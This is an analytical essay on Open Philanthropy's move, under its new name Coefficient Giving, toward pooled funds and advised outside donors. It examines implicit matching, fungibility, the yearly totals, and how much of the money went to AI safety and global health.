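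Finally, Berger and Givens argued that the field had too little money. They estimated that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI. The comparison shows that AI safety was a small field, but not how much good another dollar would do there. To argue that more money would help, they pointed to funding opportunities they knew of and to past grants, such as support for Cybench, a test of AI models' hacking skills that evaluators use before models are released. These successes are evidence that philanthropy can help, but they don't show how good the grants offered to outside donors would be.

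By the following spring, it was less clear that a lack of money was limiting AI safety work. In a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years. He said most of that money was waiting for the few people able to find and vet grants. In the comments, however, he added that money from other sources was still scarcer than money from Coefficient Giving. The argument for having a variety of funders had therefore held up better than the argument for more money from any source.

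### The implicit match

Many of Open Philanthropy's top AI grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any one source. Berger and Givens pointed out that this can create an implicit match, in which each dollar from another donor allows Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. Open Philanthropy had also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches.

The size of the implicit match depends on the grantee's limit. Suppose a grantee lets one funder supply at most a share s of its budget. If other funders give X, Good Ventures' grant G must satisfy G ≤ s(G + X), and so G ≤ X × s/(1 − s). Each extra outside dollar allows Good Ventures to add up to s/(1 − s) dollars, as these illustrative limits show:

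| Largest share from one funder | Extra allowed from Good Ventures per outside dollar | Largest increase in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0.43 | $1.43 |
| One third | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| One half | $1.00 | $2.00 |

Funders can also set limits. In Aspen Institute's *An Interview with Chloe Cockburn of Just Impact Advisors*, Cockburn, who once led Open Philanthropy's criminal justice programme, mentions funders that will not provide more than 30% of an organisation's budget. If a grantee insists that Good Ventures provide less than half of its budget, Good Ventures can match each dollar from other donors with only slightly less than a dollar, so Berger and Givens' figure is the top of the range for such groups.

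For example, a think tank that can get at most half of its budget from Good Ventures might receive $2 million from Good Ventures and $2 million from other donors. If a new donor gives $500,000, Good Ventures can raise its grant to $2.5 million, and the budget grows from $4 million to $5 million.

If Good Ventures had been giving only $1 million, it could already have doubled its grant without exceeding the limit, so the new gift would not bring in any more of its money. There is also no match if Good Ventures would not have given more anyway, perhaps because it thinks the group has enough. The match can't apply to work that Good Ventures refuses to fund, so a donor cannot get both advantages from the same gift.

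Even when the match works, the extra dollar may not be new money for philanthropy. Good Ventures is spending down its founders' fortune, so it would probably have used that dollar for something else eventually. The match does additional good only to the extent that the grantee uses the money better than the alternative would have.

### Two to five times as cost-effective

Berger and Givens said the grants they recommended to outside funders were typically "2-5x as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding". The comparison is with the last dollars Good Ventures spends on AI safety, on grants that only just meet its standard, rather than with its average spending. In his 2026 letter, Berger wrote that many of Coefficient Giving's best grants had been far better than its marginal ones.

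Open Philanthropy has historically tried to make the last dollar equally useful wherever it is spent, so a gap this large needs explaining. If staff find a grant three times as good as the weakest one on their list, they should normally recommend it to Good Ventures and drop the weakest. The gap can persist only if something prevents this. Good Ventures may not want to fund the work, or the grantee may need a different kind of donor or have reached its limit on money from one source.

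These obstacles could plausibly produce a multiple of that size. Under Open Philanthropy's rule of thumb about diminishing returns, the next dollar does twice as much good in a line of work with half the funding of an equally promising one, and five times as much in one with a fifth of the funding. Funding gaps in that range are easy to believe for work that the largest funder avoids.

The implicit match could account for part of the multiple. Suppose a dollar does v times as much good at the grantee as Good Ventures' marginal dollar does elsewhere, and each outside dollar brings in m dollars from Good Ventures. The outside dollar is then worth v(1 + m) − m, where the subtracted m is the good that Good Ventures' matching money would have done elsewhere. With a full one-to-one match, the multiple is 2 for a grantee with v = 1.5 and 5 for one with v = 3. If v = 1, the match adds nothing and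 the multiple is 1, but leaving out the subtraction would give 2.

Berger and Givens published no calculation for their "2-5x" figure, so readers cannot tell whether or how they accounted for the match. They also gave no unit of measurement. For global health, Berger had set a standard in money terms, which readers can at least dispute. Each dollar should do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The AI figure is a judgement by staff who were trying to recruit donors, though they did not charge them. Some outside donors do seem able to do more good per dollar than Good Ventures could at the margin, but "2-5x" is best treated as a rough estimate for late 2025. The advantage should shrink as new donors fund the best remaining grants.

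### The donors

In October 2025, Open Philanthropy was advising over 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety and security. By spring 2026, Coefficient Giving's catastrophic risks team was working closely with more than two dozen donors, including biosecurity donors. Muehlhauser wrote in May of "dozens" of AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give.

Coefficient Giving has mostly kept these donors' names private. In its examples of custom portfolios, it names the Livelihood Impact Fund, which supports its work on economic growth, and the Skip Foundation, for which it evaluated a method of controlling dengue fever, but not the AI donor. Its grants database has also generally left out other donors' grants, because Open Philanthropy did not want to take undue credit for them. Grantees can still know who funds them, and can tell the people they want to influence.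 Outsiders cannot check how many of these donors are conservative or European, or whether they fund work that Good Ventures would not.

The 2026 job advertisement describes these donors as a growing group in the San Francisco Bay Area, including people with deep technical backgrounds in AI. Givens said that donors who worked with the organisation tended to have large philanthropic ambitions but did not necessarily want to build a foundation or a big staff. Tuna said that most of its funding partners were not part of the effective altruism movement. Both were speaking of donors in general, not only those interested in AI.

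The amount these donors gave to AI safety is also unclear. Twenty donors giving $250,000 each would provide $5 million a year, but some probably gave much more. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, outside donors had given over $300 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in about two years, mostly to global health, so AI safety must have received less than half.

### Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund

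Donors who want advice from someone else have two main alternatives, and Berger and Givens recommended both.

Natalie Cargill founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018. It advises major donors free of charge on AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, and has ten people working on AI grants. It also runs private funds for donors who would rather not choose grants themselves. One of these funds supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, starting in December 2024, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total, according to the funder bulletin. Small donors supply little of this money. More than 2,000 people gave to Longview's public fund, but it had granted only about $3.5 million since 2022 by the time Longview decided to close it, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*.

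A few of the philanthropists around Longview are publicly known. Its advisory board includes Louis Salkind, president of the Bright Horizon Foundation, and the investor Luke Ding. Serving on the board does not mean that either takes advice from Coefficient Giving.

Longview Philanthropy does not accept donations from frontier AI companies or their founders, and its donors cannot direct its evaluations or choose its focus areas. It is less financially independent of Good Ventures. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant for Longview's operating costs, which Good Ventures' *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)* (2024) lists as $15,961,273 and Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy General Support October 2024* (2024) lists as $15,162,840. Longview still makes some different choices from Good Ventures. Two of its AI staff focus partly or wholly on digital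 minds, one of the subjects that Good Ventures declined to fund in 2024 and reopened in 2025.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) is a pooled fund that aims to act quickly on opportunities in technical research, governance and testing. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, has run it since September 2023. The fund has raised more than $30 million and committed to more than 150 grants, according to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*. Berger and Givens praised it for supporting technical safety work before Open Philanthropy expanded its own.

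### Many donors with one adviser

Whether advised donors make the field's decisions more diverse depends on where the original bias came from. Some gaps existed because Good Ventures did not want to fund work that Open Philanthropy's staff liked. A second donor can fill those gaps even if the advice is the same.

Open Philanthropy's staff were responsible for the delay in technical safety. Berger blamed difficulty in hiring senior people and disappointment with earlier grants, and said the staff had not revised their views fast enough. More donors relying on the same staff would probably not have corrected the delay. AISTOF could act earlier because it had its own manager, so Berger and Givens' point about blind spots is a better argument for giving through independent advisers than through Open Philanthropy.

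The private donor who selects grants one by one shows that individual donors make real choices. Open Philanthropy also funded people who disagreed with it and with each other, and once gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its views on AI risk. But a donor who chooses from a list can only reject grants that the staff have included. Larsen looks for suitable grants among those that have recently passed internal approval. If the AI team works the same way, its donors are mostly choosing among projects that Coefficient Giving already favours. Habryka's doubt about whether the staff could advise anyone without considering Moskovitz's reputation applies here too.

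Staff time is another constraint. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post, who had helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that he thought could use another $10 million. Muehlhauser did not discuss them individually, but said that good groups can have funding gaps because they want other funders or because his staff lack time to investigate them again. A new donor who relies on Coefficient Giving's advice can be another funder for such groups, but investigating more of them requires more grant evaluators, which Longview and AISTOF provide.

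Separate advisers can still reach the same conclusions. Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, reported in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) that Longview and Coefficient Giving had both evaluated it and were recommending it to their donors. The research group FAR.AI listed Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Having several sources of support better protects both groups against the loss of one funder. The overlap may mean that several evaluators independently recognised good work, or that they know the same people and hear about the same projects.

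## The change of name and what the totals show

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. By then it had been working with outside donors in earnest for over a year. The main practical change was that all its programmes, including the one on AI, became funds that other donors could join. By its own figures, outside donors supplied about a fifth of the money it directed in 2025. Good Ventures supplied the rest, including most of the increase from 2024.

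### The new name

In Coefficient Giving's account of the change, communications director Naina Bajekal explained that the old name led many people to think of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as the same thing, which had been a fair assumption at first but was no longer quite true. She also said the word "open" had lost some of its meaning. In 2014 it stood for an interest in many causes and for unusual transparency. Staff at the time published notes from nearly every conversation they had with experts, but they could not keep that up as the organisation grew.

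People also confused Open Philanthropy with better-known organisations. A staff member wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that some journalists had thought it was part of OpenAI, and that some potential grantees had mistaken it for the Open Society Foundations, the network founded by George Soros.

In February 2025 the leadership team agreed to look for a new name but keep the old one if they found nothing better. A naming agency suggested Coefficient Giving. A coefficient multiplies whatever it is paired with, "co" suggests collaboration, and "efficient" refers to cost-effectiveness. Several forum readers found the name nerdy or clunky. One replied that an organisation looking for multimillionaires might not need broad appeal.

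Berger described the change as fulfilling an old plan to serve many donors. When the news site Vox asked him what problem the previous arrangement had failed to solve, he answered that there wasn't one, according to *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025). The plan was old, but his answer left out that, after Good Ventures' cuts in June 2024, he himself had called reliance on one funder a structural risk.

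Good Ventures' position did not change. It planned to keep increasing its giving, and staff expected to continue all the work it had been funding. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving still called Good Ventures its "founding and most significant partnership" and described itself as the foundation's outsourced staff.

### From programmes to funds

Before the change, most of Open Philanthropy's programmes were internal divisions that spent Good Ventures' money. Only LEAF and the Abundance and Growth Fund had been set up to take money from several donors. After it, every focus area would seek money from several donors. The ten-person partnerships team would recruit the donors, and staff would choose the grants.

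Coefficient Giving's launch essay argues that there are many donors to recruit. By its account, three-quarters of the richest US billionaires have given away less than 5% of their fortunes. Donors often told staff that they didn't give more because they doubted they could find outstanding opportunities. Others don't want to build their own organisation. Anna McKelvey, whose Alpha Epsilon Fund contributed to LEAF, explained the appeal of shared funds in the Associated Press's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free* (2025): "We don't have to compete for that talent."

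Donors to a fund choose the cause, so they influence how much each cause receives. Staff acknowledged that the resulting split between funds might differ from the one they thought best, and Coefficient Giving said it was comfortable with that.

AI work became the Navigating Transformative AI Fund. This was surprising because seven weeks earlier Berger and Givens had written that they typically advised AI safety donors separately, so that grantees could have several sources of money.

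The launch essay partly resolves the conflict. It describes pooling as the general aim of every fund, but also offers custom grant portfolios in areas where a variety of funders is especially important. Someone donating to AI work can therefore contribute to the fund and let staff choose the grants, or receive a list and decide on each grant. The second route was still in use in 2026. Coefficient Giving's (2025) press release named science and global health research, global aid policy, and abundance and growth as examples of the new funds, but not AI. None of the launch documents gives a figure for outside money in the AI fund.

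The reorganisation also split the funding for a programme that trained and connected people working on catastrophic risks. Its money now came partly from the AI fund and partly from a more general Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. The programme's staff and their work stayed the same, but anyone comparing AI spending before and after the change has to check which of the programme's grants each total includes.

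### The yearly totals

Outside donors provided over $100 million in 2024, which Berger put at about 15% of the funds that Open Philanthropy "raised or directed". In 2025 they provided over $200 million. According to Coefficient Giving's letter of March 2026, the total grew by more than 50% that year, to over $1 billion.

These figures are enough to estimate the 2024 total in two ways. If $100 million was 15%, the total was about $667 million. If $1 billion was 50% more than the year before, the answer is again about $667 million. Treating the published minimums as exact amounts gives the following estimates:

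| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside donors | $100 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| Good Ventures | $567 million | $800 million | $233 million |
| Total | $667 million | $1,000 million | $333 million |
| Outside share | 15% | 20% | 5 percentage points |

Outside giving doubled, while Good Ventures' giving rose by about 41%. But Good Ventures was already giving much more, so it still accounted for about 70% of the total increase.

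Good Ventures funded $575 million of Open Philanthropy's recommendations in 2023, so its own giving was probably about level in 2024 before it jumped in 2025. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving reported that the foundation's available assets had risen by roughly 50% since the end of 2023.

Good Ventures can also give much more. Forbes put Tuna and Moskovitz's wealth at some $20 billion, according to Ground News' *One Of The World's Biggest Nonprofits Is Changing Its Name*. If that earned 4% a year, it would gain $800 million annually, about as much as Good Ventures gave through Coefficient Giving in 2025. To give away nearly all of their wealth in their lifetimes, the couple would eventually have to give considerably more than that each year. New donors could therefore increase their giving quickly without increasing their share of the total.

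### Pledges and yearly grants

Rounding doesn't change the estimate of a fifth much. If outside donors gave $205 million out of $1.1 billion, their share was 19%, and if they gave $240 million out of $1.05 billion, it was 23%.

How Open Philanthropy counted multi-year pledges could matter more. Berger's 2024 figure covers money "raised or directed", and LEAF raised $104 million that year to spend over four years, about $84 million of it from outside donors. The $84 million and the tens of millions of dollars in grants that staff recommended to individual donors add up to a little over $100 million, which matches the published figure. Open Philanthropy therefore probably counted LEAF's pledges in full in 2024, although it did not say so.

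Suppose Open Philanthropy counted outside pledges to LEAF in full in 2024, and also counted in full in 2025 the roughly $60 million that outside donors pledged to the three-year Abundance and Growth Fund. Spreading both sets of pledges evenly over their terms would cut outside giving in 2024 from $100 million to about $37 million. The 2025 figure would fall only to about $181 million, because a year of LEAF's money would offset part of the reduction. Outside giving would then have grown about fivefold rather than doubling, and its share in 2024 would have been much smaller than 15%.

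The counting method will also affect the totals for later years. If Coefficient Giving counts pledges when donors make them, outside giving could appear to fall in a year without a new fund, even while grantees receive more of that money than before.

Press coverage does not independently confirm the totals. The Associated Press reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, which matches the sum of the organisation's own figures. The Chronicle of Philanthropy ran the same story, and Vox attributed its numbers to the organisation.

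### AI safety's part in the growth

Funding for technical AI safety research, which excludes policy work, grew much faster than the organisation's total. It rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. (In March 2025 Berger had given a rounder figure of $50 million for 2024.) The $111 million increase equals about a third of the growth in Coefficient Giving's total.

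Staff achieved this partly through a public request for proposals, through which they originally planned to allocate at least $40 million. They also changed the approval process for these grants so they could move faster. Berger thought progress was now limited more by a shortage of money and skilled people than by a shortage of research ideas.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting new organisations), according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Technical safety research was therefore a little over a quarter of this total.

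Estimates of all AI safety giving are hard to reconcile. The Associated Press reported more than $580 million since the work began, while the funder bulletin estimated about $400 million for 2025 alone. The two figures must cover different things, because the difference leaves roughly $180 million for all earlier years combined, which is less than the total of the 2024 commitments and a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. The bulletin's estimate includes the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, which also pays for work unrelated to AI.

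Coefficient Giving has not published a split of its AI grants by donor, but press figures allow a rough ceiling on the outside contribution. If more than half of the $300 million from outside donors went to global health and another $60 million to the Abundance and Growth Fund, less than about $90 million remained for AI, farm animals, biosecurity and everything else over the two years. Technical AI safety alone received $203 million in that time, so Good Ventures would have paid for more than half of it even if all the remaining outside money had gone there. The ceiling would be higher if the Associated Press counted abundance and growth as global health, since Coefficient Giving manages them in the same division. Still, Good Ventures probably paid for most of the expansion in technical AI safety.

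### Grants missing from the public record

Outsiders can't settle the question by adding up individual grants. Open Philanthropy had omitted most outside money from its database, partly so that readers would not confuse it with Good Ventures' grants. This made the database almost identical to the one Good Ventures published, and in March 2025 Berger was already considering whether to retire Open Philanthropy's version.

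In November Coefficient Giving replaced the central database with featured grants on each fund's page. The new pages are more informative about pooled funds because they name contributors who are willing to be named, but they are less useful for measuring private advice. Donors who receive that advice can pay grantees directly instead of through Coefficient Giving.

The omission also affects comparisons between funders. The *AI safety funder bulletin* bases its figure for Coefficient Giving on public grants and describes the total of the nonpublic ones as unknown. Coefficient Giving's influence on the field may be larger than its estimated 72% share of funding, because that share leaves out an unknown amount that other donors gave on its advice.

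### Fungibility

Even a complete list of grants would not show how much outside donors had added to a cause, because that depends on how much of Good Ventures' money their gifts freed for other uses.

Suppose Good Ventures plans to give $10 million to AI safety and $10 million to biosecurity, and nobody else funds either. An outside donor then gives $4 million to AI safety. Good Ventures could respond in several ways:

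| Good Ventures' response | Total for AI safety | Total for biosecurity | Gain for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to its plan | $14 million | $10 million | $4 million |
| Move $2 million to biosecurity | $12 million | $12 million | $2 million |
| Move $4 million to biosecurity | $10 million | $14 million | None |

In every case, the donor's $4 million goes to AI safety grantees and total giving rises by $4 million, but in the last case the gift in effect pays for biosecurity.

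Coefficient Giving aims to make the last dollar equally useful everywhere, which suggests an outcome like the one in the middle row. Under its rule of thumb about diminishing returns, two equally promising areas should have equal totals, so Good Ventures would move $2 million. If Good Ventures divided its money among ten such areas, the new gift would raise the total for AI safety by only $400,000.

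A donor who trusts the staff to compare causes may be happy with this, but one who cares only about AI safety would not be. The implicit match at some AI grantees has the opposite effect and can make the gain larger than the gift.

In March 2025 Berger wrote that the partners' money was "not fungible" and that treating it as if it were would do them a disservice. He was describing what donors were entitled to expect more than how to ensure it, and he admitted that clear principles were still lacking. In its November announcement, Coefficient Giving went a little further and accepted that donors' preferences would change the overall split between funds. That could not happen if Good Ventures fully offset every outside gift, so Coefficient Giving implied that some gifts would not be fully offset. It did not say how much would be offset.

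### The surge of 2026

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures raised their commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for that year from $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell had committed $418 million in grants in 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), and now expected its 2026 total to approach or exceed $1 billion.

The gift started an argument about fungibility, over whether Good Ventures' giving freed up other donors' money. A commenter on *$1 billion grant to GiveWell* pointed out that the gift covered most or all of GiveWell's expected grantmaking for the year, so GiveWell's other donors could support different organisations and return later. Another commenter objected that the expected total was not fixed and that GiveWell could make more grants with more money.

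Some evidence supports the objection. GiveWell had already lowered its minimum standard of cost-effectiveness that year, from 8 to 6 times its benchmark, which let it fund more programmes. Coefficient Giving had halved its own standard for global health, to the equivalent of about 4.5 on the same scale. GiveWell could therefore lower its standard further before its weakest grants looked worse than Coefficient Giving's.

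The increase of $825 million is about four times what outside donors gave through Coefficient Giving in all of 2025. If nothing else had changed from 2025, it would have reduced their share from 20% to about 11%. They would have had to give about $400 million to keep it at 20%.

Yet expected giving by other donors was one reason for the surge. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving explains that it expected much more money for global health in later years, both from Good Ventures and from others. It reasoned that spending more now would let it fund cheap ways to save lives before other funders did, and would give charities time to grow. It called the increase a one-off and said the future money might never arrive, because much of it depended on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets".

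Coefficient Giving did not identify the assets or their owners. Shares in AI companies would fit the description. In March Berger had written that the AI boom "seems poised to drive a surge of new philanthropy", without naming any companies or donors. A commenter on *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* guessed that the gift had more to do with American aid cuts than with Anthropic or other AI investments. Another replied that the announcement did not give the cuts as a motive, although they would have left more work for donors to fund. Berger had also listed the retreat of government aid in his March letter as one reason there were more good opportunities to give.

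By September the organisation was preparing for "potentially billions" in new philanthropic money. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) breaks its forecast for global health into three uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share their owners will soon give to philanthropy, and the share of that giving that will go to global health and wellbeing. These are multiplied together, so if each turned out to be half of what staff expected, the new money would be an eighth of the forecast.

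In the same announcement, Coefficient Giving invited proposals for "Launchpad Funds", new or existing funds that each give one person responsibility for solving a particular problem. It offered up to $10 million to develop a plan and $10 million to $50 million or more to begin work. It would favour funds that could eventually use at least $100 million from other donors. It said it wanted global health to become "less dependent on any single funder, including us". Other organisations could run these funds, so outside donors would not have to rely on Coefficient Giving's staff to choose their grants.

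Berger had warned in March that AI safety spending might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff had to split their time between expanding existing grantees and helping to create new ones. By September Coefficient Giving reported that it was giving substantially more to AI safety and biosecurity and making decisions faster. It also launched Project Tailwind to encourage more ambitious AI safety projects. Staff time still limited how quickly it could use new money. Muehlhauser had written in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that when his team hired one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have granted usually stayed in an account for another year.
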